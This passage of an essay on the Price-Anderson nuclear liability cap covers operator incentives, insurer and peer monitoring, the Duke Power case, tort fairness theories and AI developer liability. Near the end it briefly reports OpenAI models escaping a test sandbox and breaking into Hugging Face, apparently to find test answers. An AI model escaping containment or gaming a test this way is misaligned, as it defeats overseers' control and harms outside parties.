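All these estimates except Horst's theoretical work compare the cap with a world in which the operator pays for everything. But a large enough accident can make any company judgment-proof, so bankruptcy acts as an implicit cap whose level depends on how much the company owns.

Horst argues for measuring the value of the legal cap against the implicit cap set by a company's assets. If a company has $30 billion and an accident costs $100 billion, the company could pay at most $30 billion even under unlimited liability, so the legal cap does not save it the other $70 billion.

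The earlier illustration gives very different results on this basis. The table compares the present $16.3 billion cap with unlimited liability for companies of two sizes. A positive number means the cap saves the industry money on average, and a negative one means the industry pays more under Price-Anderson than under ordinary bankruptcy law.

| Tail exponent | Each operator has $30 billion | Each operator has $3 billion |
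|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $13,000 | −$66,000 |
| 1.1 | $45,000 | −$140,000 |
| 1 | $61,000 | −$169,000 |
| 0.65 | $181,000 | −$339,000 |

These are averages per reactor-year. They treat all reactor owners alike, since retrospective premiums shift costs among owners without changing the total. The infinite values have disappeared because a company with $30 billion can lose no more in a $10 trillion accident than in a $1 trillion one.

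Compared with bankruptcy, the cap does not benefit the smaller company. Under ordinary law, its victims could recover $3 billion. Under Price-Anderson, they have a fund of $16.3 billion, most of it from other reactor owners. Many reactors have belonged to such companies. Koplow cites a 2004 federal audit which found that stand-alone limited liability companies owned nearly 30 per cent of American reactors. The parents of these companies are not automatically responsible for their debts. If bankruptcy law were the only alternative to the Act, it would be fair to say that the Act protects the public.

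But Congress could also have raised the cap, or required owners to prove that they could pay more. Compared with either alternative, the present cap does benefit owners. Price-Anderson combines a limit on liability with a duty to contribute to a pool. The pool is the part that helps victims, and the arithmetic gives no reason to limit it to $16.3 billion.

Horst also points out that a cap cannot be worth more to a plant's owner than the business it protects, however large the possible accident. Without the cap, a plant whose expected liability exceeded its profits would close, and its owner would lose only the profits. This limit is important to a government deciding whether reactors should exist, but it does not reduce the risk to the neighbours, who still bear all of it while the plant runs.

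### The operator's choice of precautions

The loss above the cap also disappears from the operator's decisions about safety. Suppose an operator spends *x* a year on precautions, and that the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises. The accident would cause damage *L*, and the operator would never have to pay more than *y*. The total cost to everyone, including the neighbours, is

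*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*,

but the cost to the operator is

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

The difference is *p*(*x*) × (*L* − *y*), the accident's probability multiplied by the loss above the cap. This is also the cap's value. An operator that minimises its own cost stops spending on safety when another dollar would reduce its expected payments by less than a dollar, even if it would reduce the damage to others by much more. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, with a legal limit in place of the company's wealth.

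For example, suppose an upgrade would reduce the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 100,000 per year. It would prevent $1 million of expected damage a year, but because of the cap, it would save the industry and its insurers only $163,000. The reactor's owner would save only about $1,700 of that, because its own share of the bill is a retrospective premium of $165.9 million. If the upgrade cost $200,000 a year, liability alone would not give the owner enough reason to buy it, even though it would prevent five times that much in expected damage.

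Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that it affects how much care an operator takes during an accident as well as before one. Once the damage exceeds the cap, the operator owes nothing for making it worse, so liability gives it no reason to spend money on keeping a $50 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion one.

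There is a little evidence that the size of the off-site risk does not influence owners. In 1989 Dubin and Rothwell studied how quickly plants adopted new safety equipment. According to Horst, they found that less reliable plants adopted it faster, but plants in densely populated areas did not, though an accident there would do far more damage. Owners seem to have responded to breakdowns, which cost them money, but not to the number of people living nearby. Horst thinks the liability limits may be responsible, but regulators who applied similar rules everywhere could have produced the same pattern.

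Abolishing the cap would restore only part of the missing incentive, because the operator would still ignore damage beyond the value of its assets. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, proposes repealing Price-Anderson so that private companies would take over the regulation of safety and insurance. Repeal would give rich operators more to lose and might lead them to demand better insurance. For a company that owns little besides one reactor, it would mostly replace the legal limit on liability with a limit set by the company's assets.

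### What an operator loses anyway

Supporters of the cap reply that liability is a minor part of what keeps operators careful. A serious accident destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars and ends the owner's income from it. The Supreme Court relied partly on these pressures when it upheld the Act in 1978.

Lost output seems to matter much more than official penalties. Horst reports that the industry's annual fines never reached $8 million, in 1993 dollars, from 1975 to 1991. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed a fine of about $6 million, while the owner reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement power. The owner of Three Mile Island paid a fine of little more than $1 million but spent a reported $250 million on retraining and improvements at its surviving reactor.

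Own-plant losses give owners a strong reason to prevent a meltdown but a weaker reason to contain one, because the reactor is already lost once the fuel has melted. A stronger containment building, a filter on the vents or a better evacuation plan mainly protects people outside the plant. At Three Mile Island, the containment held and the damage outside was small, but the owner still lost the reactor. Own-plant losses are therefore a poor substitute for liability at the stage when most of the harm to neighbours occurs.

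Owners can also insure their own property, which reduces what they have at stake. For a reactor then planned at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, Koplow calculated that the owner would have about $6.5 billion of cover for damage to the plant and lost production, 14 times what it would have had to provide for people outside. About half of that cover applied only to terrorist attacks, but the rest was still seven times the cover for people outside. Koplow takes this as evidence that insurers could sell more liability cover at the right price. They might, but they have reason to treat the two kinds of cover differently, because a plant can lose no more than it is worth, while damage outside it has no such limit.

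Licensing is supposed to supply the incentives that liability leaves out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a precaution whether or not it pays for itself, and can shut the plant if the owner refuses, so an operator that wants to save money on safety may be unable to. In Horst's model, safety can even be higher under a lower cap. The operator saves on insurance, and regulators make it spend the savings on precautions. If its liability were higher, the same spending might drive it out of business.

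This result depends on regulators who can see what operators spend on safety and will insist that they spend more. In the model, regulators also have no reason to care who bears the damage, as long as the total is low. Heyes doubts that regulators can ensure safety on their own. He argues that removing all of an operator's discretion would be close to having the commission run the plant itself, and that any remaining discretion would let the operator skimp on safety.

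Opponents of Canada's cap, including the City of Toronto, challenged it in court in the 1990s. They relied on the economist Ralph Winter, who testified that an internal memo showed Ontario Hydro, the province's power company, weighing the cost of safety measures and looking for cheaper alternatives. Winter concluded that the company had discretion even under regulation, and that the cap made accidents more likely. Under cross-examination he said he could not tell whether the increase was 13 per cent, 35 per cent or some other amount. The challenge failed. In 1997, after an internal review had rated safety at its plants as only "minimally acceptable", the company stopped production at seven reactors. The review criticised management and training. There is little basis for blaming the cap for either problem, but regulation had evidently left the company free to run its plants badly.

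### Monitoring by other reactor owners

If the 95 reactors in the American scheme are equally risky, there is a nearly 99 per cent chance that any retrospective premium owed by the owner of a single reactor will be for an accident at somebody else's plant. The owner would also suffer if an accident elsewhere led regulators to shut similar reactors or turned the public against nuclear power. Each owner therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, and the industry has an organisation through which owners can insist on it.

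After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect plants and criticise how they are run. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to its harsh but private reviews and to the participation of the chief executives of all the nuclear companies. Privacy lets plants discuss their failings without revealing them to journalists or opponents. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who could end up paying for its mistakes. The chairman of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear plant, called the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

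American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s. Claims Journal presents this as evidence for INPO. Reactors that break down less often are probably safer, and careless operators would have struggled to improve that much. But owners earn more when their reactors run, so they had reason to improve without pressure from their peers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules over the same period, and nobody can compare the result with an American industry that had no INPO.

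The cap also limits reactor owners' financial reason to press one another on safety. After an accident at one reactor, the other owners pay the same maximum whether the damage is $20 billion or $200 billion, though they may worry more about the industry's reputation after a larger accident. Keeping peer reviews private helps them work but prevents outsiders from checking how well they work.

### Monitoring by insurers

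American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first $500 million of liability cover, inspects plants too. Its representative says in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) that it has insured the vast majority of the commercial industry for nearly seven decades. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) describes the whole arrangement as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies.

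*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how the inspections affect the price. The pool gives each site an engineering rating and can add a surcharge to the premium of a site that does poorly. The ratings correlate with Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports and INPO's safety index, so three bodies with different interests tend to agree about which plants are worse. Trout favours a similar arrangement for AI developers and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the correlation comes from other people's research.

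Insurers may also have judged the overall risk better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study of the 1970s had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers were closer.

This is encouraging evidence, but it concerns how often a core is damaged, and a damaged core need not harm anyone outside the plant. It is little help in judging whether insurers can tell a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one. The inference from premiums is also shaky. Horst cites an earlier calculation that put the insurers' estimate at one accident in 1,700 reactor-years, though that was for accidents that would lead to claims.

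The correlation in ratings shows that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, or at least that they look for the same faults as other inspectors. It does not prove that surcharges make plants safer. The average premium for a site is about $1.5 million a year, and a reactor that stops for repairs can cost its owner that much in a day or two. A surcharge may be useful as a warning to managers, but the money is unlikely to change their decisions.

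Lawyers disagree about how much insurers in general can do to reduce risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers could sometimes regulate behaviour better than governments. Insurers often have better information, because they have to estimate risks to price them and lose money if they are wrong. Abraham and Schwarcz are much more doubtful. Insurance makes people less careful, so an insurer that inspects its customers may only be undoing some of the harm its own policies cause. To show that insurance makes an activity safer, one has to compare inspected, insured customers with uninsured ones, not with insured customers whom nobody inspects.

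Trout notes that critics such as Abraham and Schwarcz have seen insurers underprice risks to win customers, fail to coordinate with one another, and encourage customers to take safety measures for show or hide information that could be used against them in court. Some of these failures are less likely in nuclear insurance. A single pool has little competition pushing it to cut prices, and it can collect information from nearly every American plant. In an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, an owner also gains little from hiding carelessness, because it is liable whether or not it was careless.

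The pool's policy limit creates a different problem. Once an accident has cost $500 million, the insurers have paid everything they owe. They have good reason to prevent accidents, but no direct financial reason to care whether the damage reaches $1 billion or $100 billion. Trout finds that insurers have profited from this business and have kept a growing share of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests that they trust their own judgement, though they have never had to risk more than the policy limit on it. The other reactor owners have money at stake once the damage exceeds $500 million, but nobody in the industry does beyond $16.3 billion.

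## Whether a cap is a fair exchange for those at risk

Supporters of the cap say that people living near a plant give up any claim above a fixed sum, and in return can recover damages without proving carelessness, from a fund that remains available even if the operator goes out of business. In 1973 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas asked a federal court to declare the cap unconstitutional. They won in 1977 but lost in the Supreme Court the following year. That decision is still the law, but the Court decided only whether the cap was constitutional, which is a narrower question than whether the exchange was fair.

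### The neighbours' case

The Duke Power Company was building the McGuire plant on Lake Norman, about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina, and the Catawba plant on Lake Wylie, across the South Carolina border. About one and a half million people lived within 50 miles of each plant. The plaintiffs were an environmental group, a labour union and 40 individuals, some of whom lived within half a mile of a reactor. They asked only for a declaration that the cap, then $560 million, was invalid, not for money or an order to stop construction.

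It was not obvious that the plants' neighbours could sue, because no accident had happened and, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) pointed out, the Act's compensation rules apply only after one. Judge McMillan heard four days of evidence and toured McGuire, where Duke's engineers impressed him with their competence. In his opinion, published in Environmental Law Reporter as *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he found that the plants would do immediate harm by warming the lakes and releasing small amounts of radiation, and that the neighbours' fear of a disaster was reasonable. Witnesses put the chance of a meltdown that broke out of the containment building anywhere from one in millions to one in several dozen. He declined to choose between these estimates ("The court is not a bookie") and held that the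 neighbours could sue because the danger was real.

The neighbours also had to connect their injuries to the Act. McMillan made what lawyers call a "but for" finding, that without the Act's protection Duke would probably be unable to finish the plants and run them. Most of the evidence came from the industry's testimony to Congress. In the 1950s a General Electric vice president said he would recommend halting work on the Dresden reactor in Illinois if no law passed. In 1975 a manufacturer of tiny reactor parts, who believed he was the only American supplier of some of them, said he would probably stop bidding for the work.

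Duke was less worried. One of its vice presidents, W. S. Lee, testified that he would recommend going ahead without the Act as long as suppliers and investors stayed. So the finding doesn't quite prove that the plants needed a cap. A law that made only Duke liable, as the Paris Convention would have, could have satisfied the suppliers without limiting what Duke owed, though it might not have reassured the investors.

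McMillan held that the cap violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process because $560 million had no rational relation to the possible losses. Courts had valued individual deaths and disabling injuries at more than $1 million each, so an accident that killed or badly hurt 500 to 1,000 people could exceed the cap even without counting contaminated homes. He also thought a low cap would make builders and owners less careful.

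McMillan's longest argument was that the neighbours got nothing of value in return. Reactor owners had waived the defence that they were not careless, but North Carolina courts already disallowed that defence in cases about blasting, quarrying and sonic booms. Those courts relied on the principle of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the flooded-mine case that George Fletcher used to explain nonreciprocal risk. In an earlier decision, a court had said that blasting operations "should pay their own way", and McMillan expected the state's courts to treat reactors similarly. The cap also applied even if the operator had been grossly negligent or had caused the accident wilfully.

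The defendants compared the Act with the international limits on what airlines owe for a passenger's death, and with workers' compensation, which pays injured employees moderate sums without proof of fault. McMillan rejected both comparisons. A passenger can stay at home, but a reactor's neighbour "has no option at all". And a neighbour's payment, unlike an injured worker's, depends on how many other people were hurt. If 1,000 people each lost $500,000, a $560 million fund could pay them all in full. If 10,000 people did, it would cover only about 11% of each person's loss.

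Finally, McMillan held that Congress had denied the neighbours equal protection of the law. It had sought a benefit for the whole country but put the cost on "an arbitrarily chosen segment of society", the people who happened to be in the path of the radiation. He thought this unnecessary, because Congress could make all the power companies contribute to a pool, so that their shareholders and customers would pay, or it could compensate victims from the federal treasury. Congress had begun to build such a pool in 1975, and it is now about five times as large, after inflation, as the entire fund was when he ruled.

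### The Supreme Court's answer

All nine justices voted to reverse McMillan in June 1978, but only six considered whether the Act was valid. The other three thought the courts should not have heard the case. Justice Stewart called it "sheer speculation" that a major accident would ever occur.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for the six, accepted the "but for" finding and agreed that the warming of the lakes injured the neighbours enough for them to sue. He then treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which a court will strike down only if Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The neighbours had very little chance under this lenient test, and had asked for a stricter one because their lives were at stake.

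Burger first argued that an accident causing damage above the cap was extremely unlikely. He conceded that any figure would be arbitrary to some extent, since nobody could know how much damage an accident might do, but he thought $560 million was a reasonable starting point for Congress to choose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of an accident with $900 million of property damage at one in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, 100 reactors each running for 40 years would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of at least one such accident. But the Environmental Protection Agency believed that the study had understated the risk, perhaps by a factor of several hundred. If such accidents were a hundred times as likely, the chance would be about 33 per cent.

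Second, McMillan had been confident that state courts would allow recovery without fault anyway, under strict liability, but the Supreme Court replied that no such case had ever come up. Strict liability also has exceptions for natural disasters and the acts of outsiders, and the neighbours themselves had warned of earthquakes and sabotage. The waiver was therefore worth something, though probably less in North Carolina than in states that had not accepted strict liability.

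The third point was that victims could rely on the fund more than on a lawsuit. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the largest utilities in the country, could pay no more than about $200 million in claims before becoming insolvent. With the $140 million of insurance then available, victims could have collected $340 million. After an accident that did $5.6 billion of damage, they would have received 6 cents on the dollar from Duke and its insurers, compared with 10 cents under the Act. The Act also kept the first people to sue from taking all the money.

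This was the Court's best argument, but the $340 million figure is for Duke alone. Without the Act, victims could also have sued a reactor manufacturer or a supplier whose faulty part had caused the accident, and some of those companies had more money than Duke. The argument is also weaker for a richer utility. If an operator could pay more than the cap, the exchange would leave its victims worse off in any accident where damages exceeded the cap.

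Last, Burger relied on Congress's promise to act after an accident above the cap, and cited two precedents. After a cargo of fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947, Congress passed a relief act in 1955. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, it authorised full compensation. The Texas City victims waited eight years, and Congress acted only after the Supreme Court had ruled that the government owed them nothing. In both cases victims blamed the federal government, which had directed the production of the fertiliser and built the dam. Congress might feel less responsible for an accident at a private company's reactor.

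McMillan had refused to give the promise any weight, writing that the idea would appeal to Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who always expects something to turn up. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) concluded that Congress had meant to commit itself to some compensation but had not specified the amount or how firm the commitment was.

### What the Court left undecided

The Supreme Court barely considered McMillan's point that a few people bear the losses from something that benefits everyone. The neighbours' lawyers did not press this equal protection argument on appeal, because it overlapped with their others, and Burger rejected it in a short paragraph. He held that encouraging private companies to build reactors was a good enough reason to treat nuclear victims differently from other accident victims, and that other ways of spreading the loss were irrelevant.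 Ignoring the alternatives is sensible for a judge who must decide only whether Congress acted irrationally, but the comparison that matters most for fairness is between the cap and a pool or public fund that would pay everyone in full.

The Court also left open whether an accident would amount to a "taking". The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The neighbours argued that a disaster made possible by the Act would take their property without any assurance of payment. Burger replied that the Act had not abolished their right to sue the United States for compensation under an older law, the Tucker Act. He left whether such a suit could succeed for "another day".

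No court has had to decide whether the cap is a taking, because no American accident has exceeded it. If a court did find a taking, taxpayers would owe the owners of contaminated land the rest of their losses, and much of the unfairness would disappear. But the Takings Clause protects property, so it would probably do little for someone with cancer. A court might also decide that the government had merely permitted a private activity that went wrong, which is not usually a taking.

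The neighbours argued that without the Act there would be no plants and therefore no accidents. The fund could not count as payment for anything, they said, because it only reduced a danger that the same law had created. Burger replied in a footnote that this assumed a right to be free of nuclear power, which they had never had. Before the Act they had a right to sue anyone who harmed them, he said, and Congress had replaced it with a reasonable substitute.

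This may be correct as law, but it is odd alongside the "but for" finding. The Court accepted that Duke would probably have had no reactor without the Act, yet it compared the fund with a lawsuit against a bankrupt Duke. Whether the exchange looks fair depends heavily on what the cap is compared with. Neighbours are safer with no plant than with a capped one, although they may pay more for electricity. If the plant exists either way, they are better off with the fund than with ordinary liability, at least when the operator has little money. They are worse off under a cap than if somebody promised to pay for all the damage.

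### What the Act gives and what it withholds

Fletcher would have agreed with Burger that the neighbours had no right to prevent Duke from building, even though the plants imposed a nonreciprocal risk on them. But he would have agreed with McMillan about payment, because on Fletcher's theory a victim who recovers a tenth of his loss is still owed the rest.

The Act therefore meets Fletcher's demand for liability without fault, at least after a severe release of radiation, but meets his demand for full compensation only up to the cap. After an accident like Three Mile Island, with damage far below the limit, his theory gives no grounds for objection. The unfairness is confined to very large accidents, where it could be extreme.

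The cap looks worse if the operator was careless. Under a cap, a careless reactor owner can owe less than full damages to people he endangers far more than they endanger him, whereas a careless driver owes full damages to another driver even though both expose each other to the ordinary dangers of the road. Neither of Fletcher's paradigms would support that result. A defender of the cap has to argue that the plant is worth having and could not exist on any other terms.

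One could accuse Congress of socialising a nonreciprocal risk in the 1957 Act, which let private companies keep the profits of nuclear power while taxpayers stood behind $500 million of the $560 million. The accusation does not fit the present rules for large reactors well, because they leave the residual loss with the people who suffer it. On Fletcher's theory, Congress did more for the neighbours when it socialised the loss than it does under the present rules.

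### Whether the risk is nonreciprocal at all

All of this assumes that people can tell a reciprocal risk from a nonreciprocal one. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that nobody can. She calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship but thinks its central idea is incoherent.

Hurd's main objection to Fletcher's theory is that two risks are alike or unlike depending on how one describes them. Suppose one man keeps an ocelot, a wildcat that pounces from high places, and his neighbour hangs heavy safes over the pavement. If a judge compares the risk of animal bites, only the first man imposes a risk on the other, but if the judge compares "risks from above", the risks are reciprocal. Hurd finds no principled way to choose between the descriptions. Fletcher had raised the same difficulty, and she is puzzled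 that he didn't abandon his theory over it.

The objection is serious for reactors, because their risk may be quite small in degree. The Reactor Safety Study put the yearly chance of prompt death from a reactor accident at about 2 in 10 billion for people living near the first 100 American plants. Delayed cancers would add to that, and the study may have been far too optimistic, but traffic killed about one American in 5,000 each year in the 1970s and was almost certainly the greater danger. The plants' neighbours helped create that danger by driving. The case for calling the reactor's risk nonreciprocal therefore depends on its difference in kind, which is the part of the test that Hurd attacks.

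Still, some descriptions are more useful than others for deciding who should pay after a disaster. For that purpose, it matters whether an accident could ruin thousands of people at once and cause more damage than the responsible party could pay for. A reactor accident could do this, but so could an accident at a large dam or a chemical works, so it would be hard to justify treating reactors as unique. Households would still belong in a different category, because an accident with a household's car could not cause damage on that scale.

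Hurd's second objection is that a risk that never leads to harm wrongs nobody. If a safe hangs over someone who never learns of it, and it never falls, that person is no worse off. But on Fletcher's theory the risk itself is unfair, because the person who imposes it gains freedom by making others less secure. Hurd concludes that Fletcher should want to tax people for the risks they impose, whether or not anyone gets hurt, instead of making them pay for accidents. She means this to discredit the theory, since someone would have to add up the dangers from every household's dogs, ponds, dead trees and boomerangs.

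This second objection does not help to defend a cap, whatever its force against Fletcher. The limit applies only once an accident has done more damage than the fund can pay for, and by then people have certainly suffered harm. Duke's neighbours also knew of the danger. Some had already moved away, and Hurd counts fear as a harm. She argues that tort law should correct unjustified harm, which leaves open whether harm from a carefully run reactor is unjustified. Answering that requires an account of fairness that doesn't depend on whether risks are reciprocal.

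### Whether customers return anything

Gregory Keating's basic principle in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents* (2000) is that people who benefit from a risky activity should also bear its costs. He gives some weight to Fletcher's distinction between reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks, but thinks the distribution of harm matters more than the distribution of risk. For example, two drivers may run equal risks, but only one may end up in a wheelchair.

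Unlike Fletcher's account, this one takes benefits into account, and many of Duke's neighbours would use its electricity. Keating discusses the similar case of petrol tankers, which can explode and which most people will never send down a road. Even Manhattan residents who do not drive benefit from the tankers, because they depend on taxis and deliveries. Keating regards this as a good reason to allow the tankers, but not as a reason to leave the person burned in a crash without compensation, because the benefits go to many people and the harm to a few. Without compensation, he adds, victims must also live with the knowledge that their community will use up their lives and property whenever that is to its advantage.

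The McGuire plant, for example, could supply about a million people. If the cap is worth $600,000 per reactor-year, as the Congressional Budget Office estimated for a later and higher cap, it saves the company $1.2 million a year on the plant's two reactors, or $1.20 per customer if the company passes it all on. The 1.5 million people within 50 miles, who might be hurt, give up the same $1.2 million in expected compensation, or 80 cents each. On average, someone who lived in the region and bought the electricity would come out about 40 cents a year ahead. The cap's value is very uncertain, but a different estimate would change both amounts in proportion.

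Before any accident, then, the exchange may be reasonable for the region as a whole. It is worse for a family half a mile from the reactor, which gets the same $1.20 as a family 40 miles away but bears much more of the risk. After a very large accident, a family whose house is contaminated loses most of what it owned, while customers elsewhere have saved a little on their bills. Customers give something back for the risk, but it goes to everyone on the network rather than to the people who need it.

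Keating allows an exception for losses that injurers cannot insure against. If strict liability would merely ruin the injurer instead of the victim, he thinks it may be fairer to leave the loss with the victim and save the cost of litigation. The exception applies only within a group whose members all endanger one another, so that each is as likely to be the injurer as the victim. Insurers have never offered enough cover for the worst reactor accidents, but a reactor owner still falls outside the exception because the people around a reactor will never be in the owner's position.

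Slavny would give up reciprocity and ask who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. For reactors, asking who could have avoided the risk mostly leads to the same conclusion as Fletcher's test. The operator chooses the site, the design and whether to build at all, while a neighbour can avoid the danger only by moving and cannot buy insurance against it. Asking who benefits gives a less clear answer, since a customer might have a weaker claim than somebody downwind who gets no power from the plant. Keating (2025), in *Book Review, Wrongs, Harms and Compensation*, praises a later book by Slavny but warns that moral criticism of tort law can fail if it starts from an inadequate account of that law. Their disagreement matters less here than it might elsewhere, because neither man's principles give an operator much reason to leave a nearby family uncompensated.

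### Whether a vote in Congress counts as consent

People living near reactors could vote like everyone else, and the legislators they helped elect passed the Act and have renewed it several times. That gives a court good reason not to interfere, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who lose by the arrangement have agreed to it. A majority can vote for cheaper electricity at the expense of a minority, and the households closest to a reactor are a minority in every state.

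A better argument for consent depends on when Congress voted. In 1957 hardly anybody knew where utilities would build reactors, so a legislator had to consider that the risk might fall on almost any district. People who don't know whether they will win or lose have a reason to choose fair terms. Keating likewise judges a risky practice by whether it benefits potential victims as a class in the long run, before anyone can tell who will be hurt. But this uncertainty disappeared as utilities chose sites. Sixty-three private plants were running by 1978, and in later votes most members of Congress could know whether their constituents lived near one.

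Even in 1957, people who did not know where the plants would be had good reason to ask for full compensation, since any of them might have needed it. They might have accepted a cap if the only alternative was no nuclear power. But Congress could have limited what the companies owed and promised that the government would pay the rest, however large. That would have given companies the protection they demanded without reducing victims' compensation. The 1957 Act did limit what the companies owed, but it committed the government to pay the rest only up to a fixed amount.

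Some neighbours have consented more directly. Forecasters expected the population within 50 miles of each Duke plant to grow from 1.5 million to about 2 million by 2000, and many of the newcomers would have known about the reactors before they came. A person who buys a cheaper house beside a working plant has accepted some of the risk, although perhaps without knowing about the cap. People who already lived there had what McMillan called a "Hobson's choice" between leaving their homes and living in fear. Children had no choice, and they could suffer the effects of radiation for the longest time.

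### Taxpayers or victims

If Congress did pay for all the damage above the cap, a $100 billion accident would require about $84 billion, or roughly $630 per American household. If the 1.5 million people living around the plant bore that loss instead, it would average $56,000 per person, and the actual losses would be far more concentrated. The government could borrow the money and repay it over decades, while many of the victims could not recover at all.

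For Fletcher, this would be enough to cure the unfairness to victims. Keating would also ask whether the right people were paying. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997), he defends the rule that a business should bear the cost of accidents characteristic of its activities, so that its owners and customers pay rather than strangers. Fletcher had objected that spreading losses is a matter of distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares costs and benefits, and that tort law should depend only on what one person has done to another. Keating answers that his rule does depend on what the business has done, because it chose to impose the risk and profited from it.

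Under Keating's rule, retrospective premiums are fairer than a federal indemnity. Reactor owners pay the premiums and can try to recover the money from their customers. A household in Washington State that gets all its power from dams would have to help pay for a federal indemnity. That household has a complaint, though a much smaller one than the family with the contaminated house has. McMillan thought the household would benefit indirectly from a larger national supply of electricity.

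It is also easier to argue that taxpayers have consented than that victims have. Legislators who commit public money to cover a loss bind the majority that elected them, and voters who object can replace them. If legislators leave the loss with victims instead, it falls mostly on people outside that majority. A vote in Congress therefore answers the taxpayer's complaint fairly well but the neighbour's poorly.

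Congress could meet most of the taxpayer's complaint by charging reactor owners a yearly fee for unlimited public cover above the cap. This would be close to the tax on risk that Hurd presented as an absurd consequence of Fletcher's theory. Her practical objection has little force here, since the government would have to assess only 95 reactors rather than every dog and pond in the country. The fee would still be hard to set, because estimates of the cap's value differ widely. Taxpayers would subsidise reactor owners if it were too low, and owners would overpay if it were too high, but victims would receive full compensation either way.

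## Proposals to cap, insure or leave open the liability of AI developers

Frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. No general American statute caps what they owe after a disaster, requires them to insure against one, or commits public money to compensating victims. Several proposals to change this borrow from the nuclear scheme, but not all of them include its liability cap.

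### What developers owe today

Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by an AI system must show that the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should instead apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting or keeping a tiger.

According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, does damage, or on how careful a developer has to be. The company that trained the model and the customer who gave it instructions can each blame the other.

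Developers have written caps into their own contracts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limits its liability to a business customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). A company that paid $100,000 in that period could recover no more than $100,000, even if a model's mistake cost it $10 million. The main exception is for intellectual property claims. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and other developers offer similar terms.

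A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so these caps don't apply to strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no contract limited what it could claim or entitled it to anything. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when Allen wrote in September.

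California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This is a limit on fines rather than a liability cap, so victims can still sue for their own losses under ordinary law.

The European Union has not settled the question either. It withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. It extended its rules on defective products to cover software, but Allen expects little change because few people had won claims under the old rules.

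### Insurers in 1957 and now

Allen's paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes insurers withdrawing cover for AI losses. In 2026 more than 60 insurance groups filed for permission to exclude these losses from ordinary business policies, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer's filing excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint.

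Insurers that have permission to exclude AI will not necessarily do so. AIG, for example, has obtained the option but says it has no plans to use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead of refusing them. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect the worries to prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes start-ups and specialist insurers moving in to fill the gaps, including Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

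The specialists' policies cover only $25 million to $50 million per customer at most. OpenAI has reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic is paying five times that amount, $1.5 billion, from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

In 1957 insurers offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, which in today's money is more than twice OpenAI's reported cover. Allen is therefore wrong to write that they would not cover reactors at any price utilities could pay. Like nuclear insurers then, AI insurers have little loss data and fear a single ruinous claim. But a reactor accident happens in one place, while a defect in an AI model could harm thousands of businesses that use it at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, says insurers cannot afford one mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

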